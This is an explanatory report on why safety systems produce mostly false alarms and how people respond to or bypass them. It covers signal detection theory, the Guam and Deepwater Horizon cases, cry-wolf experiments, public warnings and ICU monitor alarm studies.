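# Operators who bypass safety systems after false alarms

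## Why cautious safety systems give mostly false alarms

A safety system watches for signs of danger and, when it finds them, warns somebody or acts itself. The people who work with such systems sometimes silence them, switch them off or have them weakened, often because most of the alarms are false. This had happened at Guam's airport. Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 descending towards the airport in darkness and heavy rain flew into Nimitz Hill, about three miles short, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar included a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. It had produced so many nuisance alerts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had largely disabled it. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, the system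 could still give an alert only in a band one mile wide, between 54 and 55 nautical miles out.

According to the full *Aircraft Accident Report*, when investigators later simulated the approach with the inhibition removed, an alert appeared on the controller's display about 64 seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the probable cause was the crew's poor preparation and monitoring of the approach. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the FAA, names the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system as a contributing factor. It is harder to say whether the warning would have saved the flight. The controller had stopped monitoring the aircraft, though an audible alert might have drawn him back to it. The crew did not respond to several cockpit alerts in the last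 45 seconds of the flight before they tried, too late, to climb away.

Poor equipment causes some false alarms, but even a system with excellent sensors and a rationally chosen alarm threshold can give a hundred false alarms for each true one. This is largely because dangers are rare and missing one usually does far more harm than a needless alarm.

### Kinds of unwanted alarm

Regulators, engineers and psychologists use the terms for unwanted alarms slightly differently. In this report, a false alarm is an alarm or automatic action that occurs when the condition the system exists to detect is absent. A nuisance alarm is correct by the system's rules but requires no action from the operator. A spurious trip is an automatic shutdown of a plant or machine when no dangerous condition exists.

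The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance for airliner manufacturers, defines a false alert more narrowly, as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. Under the wider definition, a working sensor also gives false alarms whenever ordinary noise resembles danger. For car collision warnings, Lees and Lee's *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* distinguishes false alarms, which are random and which the driver cannot interpret, from "unnecessary" alarms, which occur in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not.

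Whether an alarm is false or a nuisance depends on how the danger is defined. For example, if an aircraft on a safe approach dips below a programmed altitude, the alert is correct but a nuisance if the system is meant to detect aircraft below that altitude, and false if it is meant to detect aircraft about to hit the ground. The calculations below count every alarm without a real danger as false. The distinction still matters for reducing alarms, because a broken sensor needs repair, whereas a nuisance alarm needs a better rule or an inhibit, which is a built-in rule or a switch that stops the system from alarming in certain conditions.

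Some safety systems warn a person, some act by themselves, and some warn first and then act. A warning protects only if the person who receives it responds, so that person can defeat it by doing nothing. A system that closes a valve or applies the brakes needs nobody's cooperation at the moment of danger, so to defeat it somebody has to disconnect it, override it or change its settings. Its false alarms also tend to be more disruptive, since a needless shutdown can stop a plant, while a needless warning takes a few seconds of attention.

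### Evidence and thresholds

Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, describes how any detector, human or mechanical, trades false alarms against misses. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps and sees what may be a human outline. The theory assumes that this evidence combines into a single number, x, which tends to be larger when somebody is there. Because fog, sound and the senses vary, x can differ from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same.

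Over many occasions x therefore forms two distributions, one for occasions with a signal and one for occasions without, and the two overlap. In the standard model both are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, and the signal curve lies further to the right. Within the overlap no rule can always tell them apart. The detector can only apply a threshold, giving an alarm when x is above it and staying silent when x is below. Four outcomes are possible:

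| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger present | Hit | Miss |
| Danger absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of dangerous occasions on which the alarm sounds. The false-alarm rate F is the share of safe occasions on which it sounds. On the graph, H is the area under the signal curve to the right of the threshold, and F is the corresponding area under the other curve.

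How well the detector separates danger from safety is a different matter from where its threshold lies. The measure of separation is the sensitivity, d' ("d prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which the no-signal curve has its centre at 0, the signal curve has its centre at 2, and the threshold is 0.5. The hit rate is then 0.933 and the false-alarm rate 0.309, which gives d' = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. Moving the threshold while leaving the curves alone gives the following:

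| Threshold | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold always increases both the dangers caught and the false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the only way to raise H while reducing F is to make the curves overlap less, which for a machine means better sensors or better processing of their signals. They also caution that the assumption of equal widths is often doubtful, and that d' varies with the threshold when the widths differ. Unequal widths would change the figures in the table but would not remove the tradeoff between catching dangers and avoiding false alarms.

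Better sensors help, but they don't remove the problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) listed cheap and reliable radars, low-noise sensors and accurate algorithms among recent advances, but still found that practical constraints made perfect detection difficult. Readings from safe and dangerous situations still overlap somewhat, so somebody has to decide where in that overlap to set the alarm threshold.

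### Why designers choose a low threshold

The best threshold depends on how common the danger is and on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of danger before any evidence comes in. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm compared with correct silence, and C_M the cost of a miss compared with a hit. Suppose that the evidence x leaves a probability q that the danger is present. Sounding the alarm then carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA, and staying silent carries one of q × C_M. The alarm is the better bet when

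q / (1 − q) > C_FA / C_M

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the prior odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence x is when the danger is present than when it is absent. Rearranging gives the optimal rule, which Landy derives in the same way from a table of payoffs: sound the alarm when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_M)

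The threshold for sounding an alarm should be higher when danger is rare and lower when a miss would be very harmful. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Hardly any suitcases contain bombs, which is a reason to require strong evidence, but a false alarm leads to a search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss may lead to the loss of an aircraft. If danger is present on 1 occasion in 10,000 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile only when the evidence is at least 9,999 times more probable under danger than under safety. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about 0.01, so the system should sound the alarm even on evidence that is a hundred times more probable under safety than under danger.

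This can produce an alarm that sounds on most safe occasions. In the bell-curve model the threshold lies at d'/2 + ln(β)/d', where β is the required likelihood ratio. For the detector with d' = 2, a β of 0.01 puts the threshold at about −1.3, and the alarm then sounds on about 90 per cent of safe occasions. The formula gives this result because it holds the costs fixed and leaves out any change in how operators respond. In practice, that assumption matters a good deal to the choice of threshold.

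Solving the first inequality for q shows that the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). If C_M is a thousand times C_FA, this threshold is about 1 in 1,000. Of the alarms that only just cross it, about 999 in 1,000 are false, even though the threshold is set correctly. Alarms based on stronger evidence are more often true, so the overall share of true alarms will be higher, by an amount that depends on the sensors.

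Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, report that designers typically set the alert threshold low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. The two researchers built an alert that warned student pilots of conflicts with other aircraft, and tested it with 46 conflicts and 34 harmless encounters in each condition. Lowering the threshold from neutral reduced the simple yes-or-no version's misses from 10 to 4 but raised its false alarms from 10 to 16.

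Safety systems are also cautious because a warning must come early enough for someone to act, so it has to rely on a prediction. Jones's master's thesis on car collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is more likely to prove unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the threat has since gone away.

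### Rare dangers and the share of true alarms

What an operator most wants to know on hearing an alarm is how likely it is to be true. Neither H nor F gives the answer. The quantity wanted is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, and it follows from counting. Out of N occasions, pN are dangerous, and the system gives an alarm on pHN of them. The other (1 − p)N are safe, and it gives an alarm on (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms, N cancels:

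PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

If a danger is present on 1 occasion in 10,000, there are 100 dangers in a million occasions. A very good detector, with H = 0.99 and F = 0.01, catches 99 of them. (Its d' is about 4.7, far higher than that of the detector in the earlier table.) It also gives false alarms on 1 per cent of the 999,900 safe occasions, or 9,999 times. The operator hears 10,098 alarms, of which about one in a hundred is true.

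The same detector looks quite different where the danger is common:

| Probability of danger, p | PPV with H = 0.99 and F = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The equipment is the same in every row. A maker who tests a detector on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases will get the results in the first row, but the buyer may get those in the last. Of the 58 alarms from Wickens and Colcombe's low-threshold alert, 42 were true, because conflicts made up more than half of the encounters. If H and F stayed the same but only 1 encounter in 1,000 involved a conflict, about one alarm in 500 would be true. All such figures depend on whether an "occasion" is defined as, for example, one landing approach or one second of radar data, because that choice affects both p and F.

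The designer of the very good detector could raise the threshold until half the alarms were true. In the bell-curve model, this would cut false alarms from 9,999 to about 80 in a million occasions, but it would also raise the number of undetected dangers from 1 to about 19 of the 100. Control room operators who are tired of false alarms might find this worthwhile. The people exposed to the 18 additional undetected dangers would not, and a designer who regards a miss as a catastrophe will usually refuse to make the change.

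Operators do not see H and F. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue that experience can teach operators roughly how often an alarm is true, but not the technical properties behind that figure. They add that PPVs below one half are much more common in the field than higher ones. Silence is much more reliable in the worked example, where the system stays silent on 989,902 occasions and is wrong on one of them. An operator may therefore have excellent grounds for reliance, which means trusting that all is well while the alarm is quiet, but poor grounds for believing any particular alarm.

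### How the protection is lost

The person who hears mostly false alarms can respond to them in several ways, and other people can intervene before that person hears anything.

| What happens | Who does it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | The person who receives the alarm, such as a nurse, pilot or driver | A working system, with help arriving late |
| No response | The same person | A working system that nobody heeds |
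| Silencing | The same person, or a colleague nearby | Often a light or a message without the sound |
| Switching off or overriding | Operators, drivers or maintenance staff | Nothing from that function until somebody restores it |
| Desensitised settings | Users, supervisors or technicians with access to the settings | Detection of only the larger or nearer dangers |
| Weakening in advance | Designers, managers or regulators | Whatever the design or the policy leaves in place |

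Slow response and no response are the usual signs of the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced false alarms answer later alarms more slowly or less often. Both responses leave the equipment intact. The other four are forms of bypass, which is any step that removes a safety function while the equipment keeps running.

Regulators allow some of these steps. The US rule on airliner alerts, as quoted by the FAA (2022), requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. They must also let the crew suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when it is caused by a fault in the alerting function and interferes with safe flying. To keep this from becoming a habit, the FAA's accompanying guidance says that the control must not be so readily available that pilots operate it by reflex, and that pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the primary means.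 Silenced sounds should normally re-arm themselves. The guidance also recommends inhibiting alerts that would dangerously distract the crew or tell them nothing useful. When pilots set an inhibit by hand, the cockpit should show clearly that it is in force. Inhibits of this sort give up little protection, whereas the one at Guam gave up nearly all of it.

A bypass is hardest to notice when the safety system was weakened in advance, because the person at the controls may have had no part in it. Eleven workers died when the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited" because the rig's managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning, Claims Journal (2010) reported. PBS's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled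 Before Explosion, Technician Says* reports that the alarm had been inhibited for a year. Williams also testified that he had reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him that the orders were to leave it that way.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the rig's owner, Transocean, replied with statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms. It also provided part of an inspection report from that April, which found no gas detectors in fault or inhibited. *Critical Alarms*, an article on the maritime site gCaptain, disputes the motive as well. It says the alarm still sounded for the watch on the bridge, and the setting stopped only the automatic steps, such as waking the crew, which seemed unnecessary with so many people aboard and on watch. If that is right, the managers' setting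 left the sleeping crew dependent on somebody on the bridge to decide that this alarm was real.

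## How people respond to unreliable alarms in experiments

Experimenters test how false alarms affect behavior by varying the share of alarms that are true, keeping the rest of the task the same, and measuring how often and how fast people respond. Accident inquiries cannot make this comparison because they cannot rerun an accident with fewer false alarms. In most of these experiments, people respond less when more of the alarms are false. Researchers agree much less about the size and cause of this effect, and some studies of public warnings find no effect.

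### Threats that came to nothing

Much of this research goes back to *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book by the psychologist Breznitz. Breznitz told participants that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, which they could watch approaching on a clock, and measured their fear by their heart rate and the electrical conductivity of their skin. After the shock was cancelled, a new threat frightened them less. Their fear dropped more if the cancelled threat had seemed probable, or if the new threat closely resembled it. Explaining why the first shock had not come did not restore the credibility of the warnings.

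In some of the experiments, participants could also protect themselves. Three warnings, A, B and C, filled the three minutes before the shock, and participants could act at any time during them. Breznitz found that most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. They seem to have decided based on the first signal, without waiting for the later ones to confirm it.

Fear in a laboratory may differ from fear of a real disaster. In the experiments, cancelling the alarm calmed people. On 13 January 2018, the state of Hawaii mistakenly warned residents by phone of an incoming ballistic missile, and corrected the message 38 minutes later. Anxiety in Twitter posts rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the all-clear, and according to UCI News, the University of California, Irvine's news service, it persisted after officials announced that the alert was false. Some people did not know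 whether to believe the correction.

### Answering alarms in proportion

Fear is also only an indirect guide to what people do. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, counted responses instead. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, combining a green, yellow or red light with a low-, medium- or high-urgency sound from civil aircraft cockpits.

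About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. They answered roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true, and roughly a quarter when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent followed an all-or-none strategy. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the experiment, these students answered every alarm when three-quarters were true and none when a quarter were true.

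Matching is a poor strategy for somebody who cannot tell which alarms are true. Suppose that such a person answers a share r of the alarms. The share of correct decisions is then

r × PPV + (1 − r) × (1 − PPV)

With a PPV of 0.75, matching gives 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 63 per cent correct, while answering every alarm gives 75 per cent. With a PPV of 0.25, matching again gives about 63 per cent, while ignoring every alarm gives 75 per cent. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the best policy may change from ignoring every alarm to answering every alarm, but it is still one or the other. A person should answer every alarm if the PPV exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). This is the formula that gave the designer's threshold, but the values now reflect how bad each error is for the operator. If ignoring a true alarm is four times as bad as answering a false one, the cut-off is 0.2,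 so the person should answer every alarm even when only a quarter of them are true.

Probability matching would also remove much of the benefit of a low threshold. If operators respond to a share of alarms equal to the PPV, they respond to a share of dangers equal to H × PPV. The table below applies this to the earlier detector with d' = 2, assuming danger is present on 1 occasion in 100.

| Threshold | Dangers that set off the alarm | Alarms that are true | Dangers that get a response |
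|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | 16% | 54% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 0 nearly doubles the number of dangers detected, but cuts the number acted on from about 9 in 100 to about 2. Operators who answer every alarm would act on every danger detected, so for them the lowest threshold protects best. The right threshold therefore depends on the people who will hear the alarm. These figures are extrapolated, because Bliss and colleagues tested no alarm that was true less than a quarter of the time. The figures also rest on the assumption that operators have no information except the alarm.

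### Checking, workload and urgency

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did a quality-control job with the help of an alarm system while also attending to one or two other tasks. The alarms were true 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. When half of the alarms or fewer were true, most students settled on one of two strategies, and both left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

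In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the raw data, although this took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. It stayed small in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, an additional task changed how people responded, as the researchers had expected, since people with more to do have less time for checking. When PPV is low, people are therefore much more likely to keep responding to an alarm they can verify at a glance than to one from, say, a remote smoke detector, particularly if they are not already overloaded.

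People may also be less likely to adopt an all-or-none strategy when they can check alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own studies, in which 0 to 12 per cent of participants followed such a strategy when they could check and up to 52 per cent did when they could not. The 90-to-10 split from 1995 evidently does not hold under all conditions.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993) is a doctoral dissertation that appears to describe the same 138 students as the 1995 article. The difficulty of the main task and the importance of the alarm had smaller effects, only modestly changing how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) studied spoken alarms. Listeners reacted more appropriately to alarms they perceived as urgent, which reduced the effect of unreliability.

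People can also judge an alarm's reliability by what they are told. Manzey and colleagues write that people told that about 80 per cent of alarms will be correct tend to follow about 80 per cent of them, much as if they had learned the figure by experience. So a manual or an instructor could raise or lower the response rate before the first alarm sounds.

### Alarms and silence

An alarm system's silence is also information, so the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting as an alarm directs when it sounds, from reliance, which means trusting the silence. In Meyer's account, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Lowering the alarm threshold causes more false alarms but fewer misses, so it would reduce compliance and increase reliance. When a system seldom misses, people can stop watching the instruments and attend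 to other work.

Wickens and Colcombe found this pattern in student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft. The pilots complied less with the alerts when the threshold was lower, but did better on the tracking task. The researchers concluded that a setting with four false alarms for each miss was justified.

The benefit to other work is uncertain, however. Colcombe (2006) ran four experiments with the same kind of display for a dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, and found the opposite: more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. Wickens and Colcombe point out why results might vary. A low threshold saves the pilot from checking the display unprompted, but it also interrupts the pilot more often, and either effect could be larger. The main reason for choosing a low threshold therefore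 has to be that it catches more dangers.

Other work has cast doubt on the neat division between compliance and reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, report that Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) and later researchers found that misses reduced only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. People who had heard too many false alarms also trusted the system's silence less, even though false alarms are no evidence that a system misses anything.

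Wiczorek and Meyer then looked for the same asymmetry in 72 students who had the option of checking. Each student saw a blurred picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3, with advice from an automatic system. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for taking a second look at the picture. The system prone to false alarms was correct 60 per cent of the time when it gave an alarm and 80 per cent of the time when it didn't. A neutral system was correct 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Some of the students believed they were screening for cancer, and the others believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

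In the cancer version, students using the system prone to false alarms often took a second look after silences as well as alarms, although its silences were exactly as trustworthy as the neutral system's. In the tissue version, they took far fewer second looks, and the effect disappeared. Students using the neutral system also checked silences more often than alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer cautiously suggest that reliance is fragile because people are unwilling to miss something dangerous, whatever kind of error first made them doubt the system.

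Losing some reliance does not always reduce safety. Colcombe notes that operators of systems that seldom miss may stop looking for danger themselves, and then overlook the rare one that the system misses. An operator who doesn't trust a silent alarm does more work but can still catch that danger. Lost compliance is harder to make up for, because the operator then neglects dangers that the system has found.

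### Discounting, habituation and distrust

People may answer fewer alarms because they have correctly judged that most are false, because a repeated sound no longer catches their attention, or because they have stopped trusting the alarm system. These explanations often, but not always, predict the same behaviour.

If people discount alarms rationally, their response should depend on the PPV and on how bad it is to ignore a true alarm or respond to a false one. They should respond much less once the PPV falls below some cut-off, and the cut-off should move when the stakes change. They should check when checking is easy, and the number of alarms they have heard should matter only as evidence about the PPV. The experiments with checking fit this well, as does the work of Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) on response times. Manzey and colleagues report that participants in that study mostly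 responded at once when at least 39 per cent of the warnings were true, and shifted to slow responses when only 25 per cent were. Probability matching fits badly, because people who do it respond to some alarms and ignore others when all of them deserve the same treatment. Most people in the Bliss experiment were sensitive to the PPV but did not make the best use of it.

Habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. It should weaken the response to true and false alarms alike, grow with the number of alarms, and wear off after a quiet period or a change of sound. It may well contribute on a hospital ward or in a control room, where the same tone sounds all day, but it does not explain the laboratory results. Manzey and colleagues lowered the PPV by making faults rarer, so the participants with the least believable alarms would have heard the fewest of them. Habituation should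 therefore have affected these participants least, but they ignored alarms the most. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, the rate of checking did not change between the first block of 80 pictures and the second.

Evidence from Australia also counts against simple habituation. Brenda Mackie studied people in bushfire-prone areas and found that weariness with warnings reduced their attention and affected their response. But Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* reports that this weariness was highest at the start of the fire season and declined as the season went on, which Mackie had not expected. If people simply habituated, repeated warnings should have made them more weary.

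A loss of trust should spread beyond the alarms that caused it. People should also doubt the system when no alarm sounds, and perhaps doubt its other warnings, for some time after engineers have fixed the fault. The asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found is the best laboratory evidence for such a loss of trust, although an aversion to missing dangers could also explain it. Breznitz's failure to restore credibility by explanation fits too, because a person who merely calculated the odds would have taken a good explanation into account.

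The three causes have different remedies. People who discount alarms rationally need alarms with a higher positive predictive value or an easy way to check them, while people who have habituated need fewer or more varied sounds. Those who have lost trust may need to see an improved system perform well for a long time before they trust it again. None of the experiments cleanly separates the three causes, and in a workplace they probably reinforce one another.

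### Public warnings of natural hazards

Public warnings, where lives are at stake, provide conflicting evidence about the cry-wolf effect. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in the US state of Washington, lies below a dam with a siren that is supposed to sound if the dam fails. In July 2020 the siren and a recorded message told residents to evacuate, and the road out of town filled with cars. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and that no one joined him. One resident who had fled in 2020 said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the director of the local senior centre said the false alarm had left her organisation better prepared.

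About three-quarters of the tornado warnings issued by the US National Weather Service are false. According to Nautilus, a 2015 journal article reviewed earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods and found no cry-wolf effect in much of it. A 2019 study for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents were very bad at estimating how often warnings were false, and residents of areas with many false alarms still sought shelter at some of the highest rates.

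Their poor estimates may explain why these residents behaved differently from the students. People cannot adjust to a PPV they do not know. A student hears dozens of alarms an hour and soon learns how many are false, whereas a household may hear a few tornado warnings a year and never find out whether a tornado touched down in the next county.

Casualty figures conflict with the survey findings, though. Nautilus also cites an analysis by Simmons and Sutter (2009), who compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people than otherwise similar ones. Deaths are a more objective measure than questionnaire answers, but regions with many false warnings may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture, and it could not show whether the victims had ignored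 a warning. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also supports an effect, describing hazards with a high share of false alarms as less effective over time in prompting people to act early.

Controlled experiments on weather decisions also find that false alarms have a moderate effect on trust and compliance. LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt roads against ice, and gave some of them automated advice. One version recommended salting 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64 per cent). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68 per cent), adding two correct recommendations and nine false alarms. Although the share of false alarms rose only slightly, participants trusted the more cautious advice less and followed it less often, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective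 If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

In an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues (2023), described in Nautilus, participants could spend points on protection over ten simulated seasons. They spent less when forecasts were prone to false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants spent more, whether or not they had been warned, because they no longer believed forecasts of a safe season.

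### Students and professionals

Most of the laboratory participants were students, who lost points or a few euros for their mistakes. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A nurse or pilot has far stronger reasons not to ignore a true alarm, and in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment merely mentioning cancer changed behaviour. But a professional also hears alarms for years instead of an hour, must interrupt more urgent work to answer them, and often deals with a much lower PPV. Danger was common in these experiments. For example, half of Wiczorek and Meyer's pictures contained the target.

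The experiments also leave out much of what matters in practice. Participants could answer an alarm, ignore it or sometimes check it, but they could not turn it off or ask a technician to change its settings, and they had no supervisor who wanted fewer alarms. The experiments show that false alarms can make people respond late or not at all, but evidence on whether they also lead people to bypass the system has to come from workplaces.

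## Hospital patient monitors

Clinicians on hospital wards speak of alarm fatigue, which usually means that staff respond slowly or not at all after hearing too many alarms that needed no response. In October 2011 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US non-profit, brought 300 people together to discuss medical alarms. According to AAMI's *Clinical Alarms* (2011), they left without a standard definition of alarm fatigue, and the meanings in use ranged from a nurse overwhelmed by 350 alarms per patient per day to a patient who cannot rest because of the noise.

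### How a monitor decides to sound an alarm

A bedside monitor takes continuous readings from sensors on the patient: electrodes on the chest for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a probe that measures oxygen in the blood, and sometimes a line in an artery for blood pressure. Its simplest rules compare each vital sign with an upper and a lower limit. In the adult intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the default limits for heart rate in 2013 were 50 and 130 beats a minute, and the oxygen alarm sounded below 90 per cent. A few seconds outside the limits is enough to set off the alarm, so many alarms are for changes that correct themselves before anyone arrives.

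Other rules detect dangerous heart rhythms in the ECG. They depend on finding the QRS complex, the sharp spike at each heartbeat. If the monitor finds none for five or six seconds, it signals asystole, meaning the heart has stopped. If it finds six or more beats in a row that start in the heart's lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster, it signals ventricular tachycardia, which can lead to cardiac arrest. The monitor also gives technical alarms when an electrode comes loose or the signal is too noisy to read.

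Designers of monitors, like those of other safety systems, often choose low thresholds, as Dewan, Wolfe, Lin and colleagues explain in *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* (2017). One set of defaults must also serve very different patients. A UCSF patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the upper limit. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the separate alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. But adjusting the settings also carries risk. Keller (2011), of the safety organisation ECRI Institute, warns that staff can confuse the controls of similar devices, a mistake that was fatal in incidents ECRI has investigated.

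### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

The most detailed count of monitor alarms, by Drew and colleagues (2014), comes from the same hospital. Their study recorded far more alarms than any of the other 23 observational studies in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016). They stored every alarm and the underlying signals from five adult intensive care units with 77 beds during the 31 days of March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

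Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms and found 88.8 per cent of them to be false. They checked each alarm against all seven available ECG leads (different electrical views of the heart) and, where necessary, against blood pressure and oxygen readings. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 per cent.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
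| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm | 1,260 | 97% |

A single patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45 per cent, but that does not explain the high share of false alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the rest were false too.

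Only 9 per cent of the false alarms came with a poor signal, so bad electrodes caused few of them. More often the monitor misread a readable signal. The patient with 5,725 alarms had small QRS complexes in the limb leads but large ones in a chest lead, which the algorithm did not use. In 91 per cent of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead. Movement such as toothbrushing could look like ventricular tachycardia in most leads while leaving one clear. Pacemakers and some heart conditions widen the QRS complex, which led monitors to report ventricular rhythms that were not there. Nurses had switched on the monitor's pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients who needed it. An algorithm that used every lead could probably remove many of these alarms without missing more emergencies.

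Even true alarms seldom required treatment. Guidelines recommended treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it caused symptoms and lasted at least 30 seconds. Of the 502 true alarms for it, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds. The alarm's positive predictive value was therefore 13 per cent for the rhythm itself and about 0.3 per cent for a rhythm that needed treatment.

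Delaying alarms by 30 seconds would have removed nearly all the needless ones. But all 12 of the long episodes were cardiac arrests, and Drew and colleagues judged that delay too extreme. A 10-second delay would have removed 85 per cent of the 168 true but mostly harmless alarms, and would have alerted staff to the arrests 20 seconds sooner than the 30-second delay.

### Where "85 to 99 per cent" comes from

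Writers on alarm fatigue often say that 85 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms are false or need no action. Many probably took the figure from *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. The alert describes the figure as an estimate of the share of alarms that "do not require clinical intervention", and cites in a footnote an article from the spring 2011 issue of *Horizons*, an AAMI publication. The trade magazine *24x7* instead attributes the figure to experts whom AAMI had convened, apparently at the summit, which took place months after that issue came out.

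The percentage quoted for these alarms has changed as sources repeated it, and so has what it measures. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts false alarms at 86 to 99.5 per cent, and Xu (2025), citing other work, puts them at 70 to 90 per cent. An alarm can be correct and still need no intervention, so the percentage of false alarms is not the same as the percentage that need no intervention.

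Bonafide, Lin, Zander and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured the two separately at a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition. It was also actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. Their figures for alarms about patients' conditions, leaving out technical alarms, divide as follows:

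| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| False | 24% | 61% |
| Correct, but no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |

Most of the unwanted alarms in intensive care were nuisance alarms, which would have sounded even with perfect sensors. On the ward, false alarms were the larger problem.

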